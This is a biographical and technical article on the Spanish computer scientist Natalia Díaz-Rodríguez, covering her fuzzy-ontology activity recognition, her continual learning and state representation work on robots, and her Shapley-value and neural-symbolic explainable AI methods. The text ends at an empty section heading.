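# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez: career and research from continual learning in robots to trustworthy AI

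## Education, posts and awards

Natalia Díaz Rodríguez is a Spanish computer scientist in the University of Granada's Department of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence. She also belongs to DaSCI, the Andalusian research institute in data science and computational intelligence, which the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba share. She first worked on software that uses sensors in a room to recognise what people are doing, then worked in Paris on robots that keep learning. Since returning to Granada, she has mostly studied how to explain what AI systems do and how to check whether they are trustworthy.

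She has been a Profesora Titular de Universidad since 2024. This is a permanent civil-service post in Spain, one step below catedrática, the highest professorial rank, and its nearest English equivalent is a tenured associate professorship. Candidates compete for it before a committee. The University of Granada opened the competition in December 2023, and its rector signed her appointment the following May. The order appeared in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, on 3 June 2024 as *Resolución de 24 de mayo de 2024, de la Universidad de Granada* (2024).

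Some online descriptions of her post are out of date. On her personal site, Díaz Rodríguez still describes herself as a Marie Curie postdoctoral researcher. Her current rank is on the University of Granada department's staff page, *Natalia Ana Díaz Rodríguez*. A page with the same title in the university's research catalogue lists an earlier rank, Profesora Contratada Doctora Indefinida, which is also permanent but is held under an employment contract, without civil-service status.

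### Studies in Granada and Turku

Díaz Rodríguez earned two master's degrees at Granada, in computer engineering (2010) and in soft computing and intelligent systems (2012). She took the main tool of her doctorate from soft computing, which works with approximate and graded values where classical logic allows only true or false.

That was a double doctorate from Granada and Åbo Akademi University, a Swedish-language university in Turku, Finland. Johan Lilius supervised it in Turku and Miguel Delgado Calvo-Flores in Granada, with Manuel Pegalajar Cuéllar, also of Granada, as adviser. She defended the thesis in Turku on 24 April 2015. In 2017 she added a doctoral diploma in innovation and entrepreneurship from EIT Digital, a European body that links research and business.

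### The thesis: recognising activity in a home with sensors

Díaz Rodríguez (2015), *Semantic and Fuzzy Modelling for Human Behaviour Recognition in Smart Spaces*, deals with software that recognises everyday activities. Such software might help an older person living alone stay independent by detecting whether she had eaten or taken her medicine. Cameras and sensors pick up only fragments of an activity, such as a hand near a cup or a box moving across a table. A program that learns purely from labelled recordings can identify the activity from these fragments, but it may need fresh training whenever someone adds a sensor or changes a habit. Díaz-Rodríguez instead wrote down what the activities consist of, in a form that a program can reason over, and used a learning program only for the fragments. She and four co-authors, including her supervisors and adviser, had published the system the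 year before in the journal *Sensors* (Díaz-Rodríguez, León Cadahía and colleagues, 2014, *Handling Real-World Context Awareness, Uncertainty and Vagueness in Real-Time Human Activity Tracking*).

Such a written description is called an ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. In the *Sensors* ontology, a bowl is a kind of kitchenware that people can stack and move, and a user can perform a sub-activity such as reaching while using an object such as a microwave. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, can then work out facts that nobody entered. For example, if the rule for an activity mentions drinking ware, it will also cover a new type of cup once someone adds a one-line definition of the cup as drinking ware. Someone still has to adjust the associated weight, but the system doesn't need retraining.

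Besides definitions, such a system needs particular facts, which form a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are things and the links are relations. Each fact is a triple of thing, relation and thing, such as "Natalia, performs activity, travelling", an example from the *Sensors* paper. A second fact, "Natalia, uses object, suitcase", would join the first at the node for Natalia.

In an ordinary ontology, which logicians call crisp, each of these facts is either true or false. This works poorly when a camera only partly captures a movement. A fuzzy ontology uses fuzzy sets, to which an element can belong partially, so its facts and definitions can hold to a degree. Formally, a fuzzy subset A of a collection X is a function μ_A that assigns each x in X a number between 0 and 1. For example, a room at 22 degrees might belong to the set of warm rooms to degree 0.7. Díaz Rodríguez, Pegalajar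 Cuéllar and colleagues (2014) had built a fuzzy ontology for human activity and tried it as a proof of concept in *A fuzzy ontology for semantic modelling and recognition of human behaviour*. The *Sensors* paper added the camera and a public test.

A coffee break shows how the degrees combine. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define it by three sub-activities whose weights add up to 1: 0.3 for taking a mug, 0.3 for taking the coffee pan and 0.4 for taking milk. Now put in some made-up readings. The camera had a good view of the mug (degree 0.9) and of the milk (0.8), but an arm was in the way when the person picked up the pan (0.5). The degree of truth of "this person is having a coffee break" is the weighted sum:

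0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.74

If the milk has run out, the last term drops to zero and the degree falls to 0.42. Whether the system still reports a coffee break depends on the threshold its designers chose. A crisp ontology that requires all three parts would rule out the activity. The difference matters because sensors often fail. The paper cites a trial of assisted living in which flat batteries accounted for 51% of system crashes and lost data packets accounted for another 22%.

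The 0.74 is a degree of truth, so it measures how well the situation fits the definition rather than how likely something is to be the case, which would be a probability. The *Sensors* system blurs this distinction a little because it feeds the camera program's similarity scores into the ontology as degrees of truth and treats the result as a certainty. This is probably harmless for picking the best-fitting activity from a short list.

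The learning part of the system uses a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, to track the person's skeleton and nearby objects. It uses only the angles of the arms, because most of the activities involve just the upper body and the rest of the skeleton data added noise. It counts an object only when it comes within 40 centimetres of a hand. The program compares each new sequence with stored examples by dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one sequence in time to match the other as closely as possible, so a slow reach and a quick reach count as the same movement. It gives each candidate sub-activity a score between 0 and 1 and passes all the scores up to the ontology.

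Each household activity has a rule whose weights come from counts in the training videos. If a sub-activity accounts for 4 of the 20 sub-activity occurrences in an activity's videos, its weight is 0.2. Because fuzzy reasoning is slow, a series of filters first discards activities whose parts or order do not fit. The reasoner then computes a degree of truth for the rest, and a last filter breaks ties. For instance, stacking and unstacking bowls involve the same movements and objects, so the program compares where the bowls were before and after. Recognising an activity took 0.56 seconds on average.

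The team tested the system on CAD-120, a public Cornell University collection of 120 videos in which four people carry out ten household activities, such as making cereal or taking medicine. The abstract of the *Sensors* paper reports an accuracy of 90.1% for sub-activities and 91.07% for whole activities. The Spanish summary of Díaz Rodríguez's thesis breaks the results down further. In this table, precision is the share of the system's detections that were right, and recall is the share of real occurrences that it detected.

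| What the system recognised | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-activities | 91.5% | 97% | 90.1% |
| Whole activities, complete system | 84.1% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Whole activities, if every sub-activity is correct | 90.8% | 98.1% | 91.07% |

Both headline figures are recall, and the 91.07% holds only if the camera program makes no mistakes. The figure for the complete system is 84.1%, well above the 75.0% that CAD-120's creators reported for their own method, assuming both systems had the same help in cutting the videos into segments.

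A second reservation is that the authors wrote the rules about order by hand, mainly from watching the dataset, and so may have fitted them to the videos used for testing. They did follow good practice with the weights, learning them from some of the users and testing on a user the system had not seen. But it is unclear how well the rules would work in a stranger's kitchen. Díaz Rodríguez concedes in the thesis that extracting expert knowledge by hand took considerable work, which she proposes to reduce in future research.

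### Eleven years abroad

Díaz Rodríguez spent eleven years outside Spain, according to press items she collects on the *Media* page of her site. Besides her doctorate in Finland, that time included work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, at Philips Research, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and in Silicon Valley. She lists these stays without dates.

Her longest post was in Paris, at the engineering school ENSTA. She was assistant professor of artificial intelligence in its Autonomous Systems and Robotics Lab, and a member of Flowers, a team at the French research institute Inria that studies how robots might learn as children do. She says the post lasted four years, but again gives no start or end date. An account of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of young researchers with prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists, describes her as a postdoctoral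 researcher at ENSTA, apparently in September 2017. By about the end of 2018, she was using the title of assistant professor on an older version of her page. On 27 October 2021 she spoke at an event held by the chip maker NVIDIA as a DaSCI researcher, according to DaSCI's *AI experiences on health and interpretability* (2021). This evidence fits a period of roughly 2017 to 2021, though she may have arrived somewhat before September 2017.

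The titles of her talks show her subject changing. In February 2017, in Boston, she was still speaking about activity recognition. In April 2018, in Seville, she spoke about how robots can learn a compact representation of their surroundings. In April 2020, well before she left Paris, she gave a talk on explainable AI.

The robot work required two tools that the thesis had not relied on. One is the neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training sets these weights by starting from more or less random values and adjusting them over many examples, each time in the direction that reduces the error. A network with many layers is called deep, which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

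The other is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run, including those that earn nothing at the time but make a later reward possible. A robot arm might receive 1 when it touches a button and 0 otherwise, and it would have to work out for itself how to reach the button.

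Anyone can read the 0.4 weight beside the milk in the coffee-break rule, disagree with it and change it, but a large neural network has millions of weights, and hardly any of them means something on its own. On the older page, Díaz already described an interest in neural-symbolic approaches, which combine networks with explicit knowledge such as rules or ontologies. The *Sensors* system similarly had a learning layer below and readable rules above, but it didn't use a neural network.

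She also took part in the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme with NASA, in a team called the Earth Intelligence Engine that worked on coastal flooding. Existing flood models produced colour-coded maps or street-level pictures. The team wanted to give officials realistic satellite images of places as they would look under water, which would be easier to grasp. It used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. This training rewards realism, but a realistic image can still show water in the wrong place, so the team also built physical information about floods into the method. DaSCI's list of her publications, *Natalia Díaz Rodríguez*, includes a joint paper on physically consistent satellite imagery in *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing*.

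### Fellowships and prizes after the return

One of three awards from her first years back in Granada was a Juan de la Cierva contract, from a Spanish state scheme for postdoctoral researchers. Red Leonardo's *Perfiles de los Becarios Leonardo de la Convocatoria 2022* (2022), dated 6 October 2022, lists her as holding it.

Díaz-Rodríguez's second award was a Leonardo grant from the BBVA Foundation, which belongs to a Spanish bank. The grant funds a project, and she could hold it alongside a post. Her project, IA2, started in March 2023 and was on explainable AI as a way to audit algorithms.

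The third is the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, which funded the project RRR-XAI. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists it as a postdoctoral fellowship hosted by Granada. The official title is "Right for the Right Reason eXplainable Artificial Intelligence", although she usually writes "Reasons". Her report on the project, CORDIS's *RRR-XAI*, covers 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2024. In it she mentions that the project ended early but gives no date or reason, so the fellowship probably ended before 31 October 2024. The reason may be her tenured appointment, which came five months before that date, or an earlier permanent contract. She adds that the research continued in the theses of two doctoral students.

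Díaz-Rodríguez won the regional Andaluces del Futuro science award, given by CaixaBank and the newspaper group Joly. She also won a national prize, the Juan López de Peñalver, in the 2024 edition of the Spanish Royal Academy of Engineering's awards for researchers under 40. She shared it with Rubén Tolosana Moranchel of the Autonomous University of Madrid, who works on biometric recognition and deepfake detection. According to DaSCI's *Natalia Díaz, awarded by the Royal Academy of Engineering* (2025), the academy honoured her for applying AI to "the recognition of environments", for her publications in leading journals and for passing results on to industry through contracts. The first reason sounds closer to her thesis than to the work on explanation and trust she was doing by 2024.

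## Research in Paris on robots that keep learning

Much of Díaz Rodríguez's work in Paris was part of DREAM (Deferred Restructuring of Experience in Autonomous Machines), a European robotics project that ran from 2015 to 2018 and was coordinated by the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. People seem to use sleep partly to consolidate what they have learned, and CORDIS describes DREAM as an attempt to give robots a similar process. In SiliconANGLE's *When robots dream* (2017), Díaz Rodríguez said the aim was to teach robots "with the minimal human supervision", so that they could reuse their knowledge in further tasks.

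Her own papers from these years deal with two parts of that problem: what a robot should extract from its camera images, and how it can learn a new skill without forgetting old ones. David Filliat of ENSTA co-wrote all the papers discussed here. Timothée Lesort, who worked at both ENSTA and the electronics company Thales, co-wrote most of them.

### From camera images to a few useful numbers

State representation learning trains a network φ to turn raw sensor data, the observation o, into the few variables a robot needs to act, the state s = φ(o). A second function, the policy π, then chooses an action a = π(s). For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but to drive to a target on the floor, a robot needs only its own two coordinates and the target's two.

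A network can also learn a policy directly from pixels, but Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018) note in *S-RL Toolbox* that this usually takes millions of samples. Their simulator runs a million steps in about an hour, while a real robot taking one step per second would have to run nonstop for more than eleven days.

The network isn't given the correct state, so it trains on another problem that it can solve only by finding the state. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, sort these problems into four kinds. An auto-encoder compresses the image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. An inverse model infers from two successive states which action the robot took between them. The fourth kind builds in general knowledge about the physical world,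 such as the fact that positions change gradually.

Raffin and colleagues noticed that auto-encoders leave out small objects, which is a problem if the target is small. Inverse models are good at locating the robot, because its actions move it, but their training doesn't require them to encode a target that the robot can't move.

Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, therefore combined several of these objectives in a model called SRL Splits. Its state has 200 numbers. The first 198 are used to rebuild the image and predict the reward, and the last two are used for the inverse model, so that the different objectives don't require conflicting changes to the same numbers. The team trained the model on 20,000 samples from random movements, then trained a policy on top of it. In this table, a simulated wheeled robot earns 1 point for each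 step at the target and loses 1 for hitting a wall, and no score can exceed 250.

| What the policy received | Reward after 1 million steps | Reward after 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 227.8 | 234.4 |
| SRL Splits | 205.5 | 232.1 |
| Raw pixels | 136.3 | 231.5 |
| Output of an untrained network | 116.3 | 208.0 |
| Auto-encoder alone | 97.0 | 192.6 |
| Same objectives as SRL Splits, without the split | 83.9 | 183.6 |

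The gain was in speed, since the policy trained only on pixels caught up when given five million steps. On a real robot, the early difference matters most because every step takes time.

The result did not fully carry over to every task. When a robot arm had to touch a target up to five times, SRL Splits scored 3.7 and raw pixels 2.6, but the untrained network scored 4.1. The authors suggest that random features keep enough information when the scene is simple. The caption for the comparison of design variants gives two million steps for all of them, but the 232.1 reported for SRL Splits is its score after five million. After two million steps it scored 219.5, about the same as the 223.4 of a variant with three splits.

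### Learning one task after another

A policy of this kind handles one task. Training the same network on a second task usually makes it much worse at the first, because the training changes the weights that the first task relied on. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks without access to all the data at once and without losing earlier skills.

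In ordinary multi-task training, all the data is available from the start, so the programmer can shuffle the examples together and each adjustment of the weights takes every task into account. A continual learner can't go back to old data, because its owner may have deleted it or lost the right to use it, or the robot may have no room to store it.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lesort and Vincenzo Lomonaco, then at the University of Bologna, share equal credit for a survey of the field, which they wrote with Andrei Stoian, Davide Maltoni and Filliat. Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning for Robotics*, found that most researchers tested their methods on fixed image collections or in simulation, and often left their assumptions unstated. They proposed a common description. At step i, the algorithm takes the previous model h, a new training set Tr, a memory M and possibly a task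 label t, and returns an updated model and memory:

⟨hᵢ₋₁, Trᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, tᵢ⟩ → ⟨hᵢ, Mᵢ⟩

The memory has to stay much smaller than the total of past examples. Otherwise one could simply retrain from scratch.

The framework then classifies scenarios by how the tasks follow one another. In a "single-incremental-task" scenario, the task stays the same while the data changes. For example, a network learns to tell white cats from white dogs, and later black cats from black dogs. In a "multi-task" scenario, the network moves on to a different task, such as telling cars from bikes. The name can mislead, since the tasks still arrive one at a time. In a "multi-incremental-task" scenario, an old task can return among others. Researchers should also state whether new data brings new examples of known concepts, new concepts, or both, and whether the algorithm receives the task label only during training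 or also during use. A method that needs the label during use won't help a robot that has to identify its current task by itself.

Lesort and colleagues group the remedies for forgetting into four families, though many methods mix them:

- Dynamic architectures add new parts to the network or freeze some of the old weights. Progressive neural networks, for example, add a whole network per task and connect it to all the earlier ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.
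- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. After several tasks, the penalties may leave the network little freedom to learn.
- Rehearsal keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. This works well but takes up storage and can conflict with privacy.
- Generative replay trains a second network to imitate the old examples. It avoids storing them, but such networks are unstable, and the memory is only as good as the imitation.

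### Measuring more than forgetting

Each family of continual learning methods uses different resources to retain what it has learned, so a forgetting score alone can't show which is best. In *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018), Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues proposed a set of measures that also covers storage and computation. She and Lomonaco contributed equally to the paper.

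The starting point is a table of accuracies, in which Rᵢⱼ is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With N tasks, accuracy A is the average of all entries on and below the diagonal:

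A = Σᵢ≥ⱼ Rᵢⱼ / [N(N+1)/2] = (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.88 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.86) / 6 = 0.79

Backward transfer (BWT) measures how later training changed the results on earlier tasks. It compares each entry below the diagonal with the accuracy just after the network learned that task:

BWT = Σᵢ>ⱼ (Rᵢⱼ − Rⱼⱼ) / [N(N−1)/2] = (−0.20 − 0.30 − 0.08) / 3 ≈ −0.19

A negative backward transfer (BWT) means forgetting. The paper splits this measure in two so that every measure runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Remembering is REM = 1 − |min(BWT, 0)|, here about 0.81, and positive backward transfer is BWT⁺ = max(BWT, 0), here 0. Forward transfer is the average of the entries above the diagonal, which are the accuracies on tasks the network has not yet trained on.

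An older version of the accuracy measure used only the last row, which would give 0.75. The new one is higher in this case because it also counts the good results from earlier rows. That makes sense for a robot that works while it learns, but it makes less sense if only the finished network matters.

The remaining measures concern resources:

- Model size: MS = min(1, (1/N) Σᵢ Mem(θ₁)/Mem(θᵢ)), where Mem(θᵢ) is the size of the network at task i. A network that doubles and then triples its original size gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 ≈ 0.61.
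- Sample storage: SSS = 1 − min(1, (1/N) Σᵢ Mem(Mᵢ)/Mem(D)), where Mem(Mᵢ) is the space taken by stored examples and Mem(D) the space that all examples together would take.
- Computation: CE = min(1, (1/N) Σᵢ ε·Ops↑↓(Trᵢ)/Ops(Trᵢ)). This divides the operations in one forward and backward pass over the training set by all the operations spent on learning it. With the scaling factor ε at 1, a method that needs four passes gets 0.25.

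A weighted sum combines all seven criteria into one score, CL_score = Σ wᵢcᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The team tested the score on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, introducing its 100 classes ten at a time. The methods they compared included naive training, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, and cumulative training, which starts again each time with all the data so far. They also included synaptic intelligence, which is related to EWC, and learning without forgetting, which trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs.

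| Strategy | Accuracy | Remembering | Score, equal weights | Score, 40% weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.514 | 0.553 |
| Cumulative | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.489 | 0.645 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.486 | 0.637 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.577 | 0.655 |

A single score can hide trade-offs, as the paper's own results show. With equal weights, naive training comes second, ahead of both EWC and full retraining, although it gets most answers wrong. Its full marks for model size and storage make up for its poor accuracy. With more weight on accuracy, it drops to last place. Learning without forgetting ranks first under all three sets of weights tested, but the order of the rest depends on the weights. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the score optional and say it is most meaningful where a community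 has agreed on the criteria. Even then, a robot's memory is limited, and a program that doesn't fit can't run, however accurate it is. It would be safer to set a minimum for each criterion first and compare only the methods that pass.

Later work found problems with the underlying measures too. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) criticises the usual forgetting measure for ignoring that the task gets harder as classes accumulate, since picking one class out of 100 is harder than picking one out of ten. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the network has forgotten nothing. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) adds that accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. If a network's confidence in the right answer drops from 90% to 55%, its accuracy stays the same even though it has begun to forget.

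Lomonaco also founded ContinualAI, a non-profit organisation and open community, in January 2018. It runs seminars and maintains Avalanche, a free software library for continual learning research. Díaz Rodríguez has a page about ContinualAI and its mission on her website.

### DisCoRL: three skills in one network

*DisCoRL* (2019), by Traoré, Caselles-Dupré and five colleagues including Díaz-Rodríguez, Lesort and Filliat, combined state representation and continual learning on a robot. The three-wheeled robot could move in four directions and used a camera that faced down at the floor. It had to learn to reach a red square, circle a blue tag and escape from a second robot with an orange tag. An earlier version, *Continual Reinforcement Learning deployed in Real-life using Policy Distillation and Sim2Real Transfer* (2019), covered two tasks and, despite its title, left the real-life test for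 later.

Real robots break down, run out of power and need someone to put them back at the start, so the team did all the training in simulation. For each task in turn, it went through four steps:

1. It let the simulated robot move at random and used the images to train a state representation, with an auto-encoder and an inverse model.
2. It trained a policy on that state by reinforcement learning. This took several hours and up to about two million steps.
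3. It ran the finished policy, the "teacher", and saved roughly 10,000 images, each with the probabilities that the teacher gave to the four moves. It then discarded the teacher and lost access to the simulated task.
4. It trained a single "student" network to reproduce those probabilities for all the tasks so far, which took a few minutes. This is called policy distillation.

The choice of images in the third step affected how well the students performed. Images recorded during the teacher's own runs worked well. When the team instead moved the robot systematically across the whole floor and noted what the teacher would have done at each point, the students were unstable or poor, especially at circling and escaping. The formula for comparing student and teacher mattered less. The best formula gave a mean normalised score of 0.77 and the worst 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.22.

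The team changed the simulator's background colour at every step to prepare the student for real lighting. They then ran the student on the real robot, where it came close to the maximum reward in all three tasks, although it had to identify each task from the image alone. The robot did not learn anything in the real world. The team also trained a new state representation for each task, so only the policy was learned continually.

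EWC failed in the same setting. The network forgot when the penalty was weak and learned nothing new when it was strong, and the team found no value in between that worked. Progress & Compress, another published method, also failed to fit three policies into one network. DisCoRL avoids tuning a penalty because it is a form of rehearsal, but its stored images take up 554.6 MB, compared with 1.1 MB for the student. A teacher with its state representation takes up only about 5 MB, so keeping all three teachers would have needed about 15 MB. A small program that recognised the colour of the tag could probably have chosen between them. The stored data would be easier to justify if the tasks had more in common, so that one network could reuse what it had learned.

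### Continual learning since 2019

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has changed since then. Classical methods assumed that learning happens before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that training uses data collected beforehand. Systems built on large language models can now also learn while in use and store what they learn outside the network, in written memories or libraries of skills. Forgetting remains a problem when developers retrain the weights. Hou and colleagues cite tests in which training on a series of new tasks damaged a language model's general ability, instruction following and safety alignment. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to do less damage.

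The outlook has changed more for robots. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studies large models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements. With simple rehearsal and a small store of old examples, these models forgot almost nothing. This result supports the family of methods DisCoRL belongs to, but the paper attributes it mainly to the models' extensive earlier training, which the Paris networks did not have.

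No method suits every kind of change. In the tests reported in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), online reinforcement learning was the best way to update a language model's knowledge, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The 2019 survey's recommendation that researchers spell out their assumptions is still relevant because, according to *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026), the field has no way to predict how much a given learner will forget on a given stream of data.

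## Research on explaining and correcting neural networks

While still working on robots in Paris, Díaz Rodríguez took up explainable AI (XAI), methods that give a particular audience understandable reasons for what an AI system does. She was the second of twelve authors on *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the field that the journal *Information Fusion* published in 2020. She was then affiliated with ENSTA and the Inria Flowers team. Her co-authors included Javier Del Ser, of the Basque research centre Tecnalia, as well as Francisco Herrera and three others at DaSCI in Granada, who became her colleagues after she moved back.

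Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and found no agreed definition of explainability. They defined an AI system as explainable if it gives details or reasons that make its workings clear to a particular audience. A table of weights could therefore explain a system to a programmer but not to a patient.

This definition doesn't require the reasons to be true, so a clear but false explanation would meet it. The review also mentions a stricter notion from earlier work, in which an explanation must accurately represent whatever made the decision.

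The review mainly distinguishes between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. A person can understand a transparent model as it is, for example by following the branches of a short decision tree. Deep neural networks are not transparent, so researchers apply a separate technique after training to explain them. One such technique, LIME, greys out patches of an image, records how the network's answers change, and fits a simple model to find the patches that mattered most. Others produce a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the answer. The review accepts that a model's performance trades off against its transparency, though some critics of post-hoc explanation dispute this.

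### Dividing credit within a team

Many post-hoc methods divide the credit for a result among the things that produced it. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this for players who earn a joint payout. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payout rises when that player joins.

Suppose agent A scores 4 alone, agent B scores 2 alone, and together they score 10. If A starts, A adds 4 and B then adds 6. If B starts, B adds 2 and A then adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives:

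A: (4 + 8) / 2 = 6

B: (6 + 2) / 2 = 4

The shares add up to 10. Each agent gets its solo score plus half of the 4 points that came from working together.

For n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

S runs over every group without player i, v is the payout a group can earn, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups the same size as S. The formula averages the player's contribution within each group size and then across sizes. A player who never changes the payout gets zero, and two players who always contribute equally get equal shares.

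SHAP, a popular explainable AI (XAI) method, treats a model's inputs as players in a cooperative game and its prediction as the payout. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) returned to the original game-theoretic idea and applied it to teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, with the agents as the players and the team's reward as the payout.

Six agents can form 64 groups and twenty can form more than a million, so the researchers estimated the values by sampling. For each agent, they picked a random group containing it, ran one episode with the agent and one without, and noted the difference in reward. They usually repeated this 1,000 times. For a team of five, that took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

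In their first test, three predators of equal speed chased a faster prey. After training, some caught the prey more often than others, and their Shapley values followed the same order. The sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. When the team gave the predators different speeds, the fastest got the highest value and the slowest got a value close to zero.

The second test used Harvest, a game in which six agents collect apples and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. One agent had a Shapley value near zero. The researchers watched it play and saw it wander without picking anything. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. Counting each agent's apples would also have identified this agent, but the Shapley calculation needs only the team's total reward, so it also works when individual rewards are not recorded.

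The values depend on what replaces an absent agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried having it stand still, move at random, or copy the actions of a teammate. In Harvest, the choice between standing still and copying a teammate changed an agent's value by 73.1 points on average, which is a lot given that an equal split of the reward among the five useful agents would be about 90 points each. Copying a teammate and moving at random gave values only 20.5 points apart. They prefer standing still because a substitute that keeps moving can bump into walls and destroy trees.

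Since the Shapley value is an average over many episodes, it can't explain a single action or game. In this form it also applies only to agents that cooperate. CORDIS lists a later paper by Díaz-Rodríguez and G. Angelotti that aims to reduce the computation needed by using Myerson values, a variant for players linked in a network.

### Comparing a network's reasons with an expert's

X-NeSyL, a neural-symbolic method for finding and correcting a network's bad reasons during training, also uses Shapley values. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) tested it on MonuMAI, a collection of photographs of historic façades from a University of Granada project, most of them taken by members of the public with a phone app.

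MonuMAI has 1,092 photographs of buildings in the Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque styles. Art experts labelled the style of each building and marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 types. A small knowledge graph links each type of element to the styles it is typical of. It links horseshoe arches to Hispanic-Muslim, pointed arches to Gothic, and portholes to both Renaissance and Baroque.

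The network, EXPLANet, works in two stages. A detector finds elements in the photograph and gives each one a confidence score. The program adds up the scores for each type of element, producing a list of 14 numbers. For example, two rounded arches detected with confidences of 0.75 and 0.60 would give an entry of 1.35. A second, much smaller network then classifies the style from this list alone.

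SHAP then estimates how much each of the 14 numbers counted for or against each style. The knowledge graph supplies the expected direction, +1 if the element is typical of the style and −1 if it isn't. For a detected element with SHAP value S and expected direction K, the mismatch is

β = max(0, −K × S)

Suppose the detector finds a horseshoe arch on a Gothic building, and SHAP gives the arch a contribution of 0.2 in favour of Gothic. The graph has −1 for that pair, so β = 0.2. In the linear version, the detector's error on that arch counts 1 + β = 1.2 times as much in training. An exponential version uses e^β, which penalises large mismatches more heavily. Another variant gives every element in a photograph the highest weight of any element in it.

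The penalty applies only to the detector, making it train harder on elements that count in the wrong direction. It doesn't directly change how the classifier weighs those elements. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classifier as another option but did not try it.

The last column in the results below shows roughly how many links per photograph differ between the network's reasons and the expert graph, so lower is better.

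| Method | Accuracy on style | Distance from expert graph |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph applied directly to the detected elements | 54.8% | |
| MonuNet, the earlier network for phones | 83.1% | |
| ResNet-101, a standard image network | 84.9% | |
| EXPLANet, first detector, no penalty | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| With linear penalty per element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| With linear penalty per photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 |
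| With exponential penalty per element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| With exponential penalty per photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 |
| EXPLANet, second detector, no penalty | 90.4% | 0.86 |

Looking for elements first did not reduce accuracy on these buildings and probably improved it. The penalty's effect on accuracy is harder to judge, because the test set was a fifth of the collection, or about 218 photographs, and the rise from 86.8% to 87.2% amounts to one photograph. The drop in distance from 0.93 to 0.55 is more substantial, but both exponential versions made the distance worse. The authors think this is because those versions concentrate on a few extreme mismatches, while the measure counts every wrong link equally.

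The measure is also partly circular because it rewards agreement with the same graph that guided the training. The explanations were meant for art historians and app users, but the study did not test whether either group found them clearer.

The method did worse on a second collection, PASCAL-Part. EXPLANet classified at most 82.4% of the objects correctly without the penalty, compared with 87.2% for ResNet-101. The best version of the penalty reduced the distance only from 0.45 to 0.42, and it lowered accuracy to 80.3%. This was partly because the part labels are sometimes not enough to distinguish two objects. A person's leg and a sheep's leg have the same label, and a car has the same list of parts as a bus.

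The design resembles Díaz Rodríguez's thesis system, in which a learning program also recognised the parts and explicit knowledge described the whole. In that system hand-written rules made the final decision, whereas in X-NeSyL a network makes it and the expert's knowledge only steers the training. This may be because knowing which elements are typical of a style isn't enough to classify most real façades reliably, as the 54.8% in the table suggests.

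### Right for the right reasons

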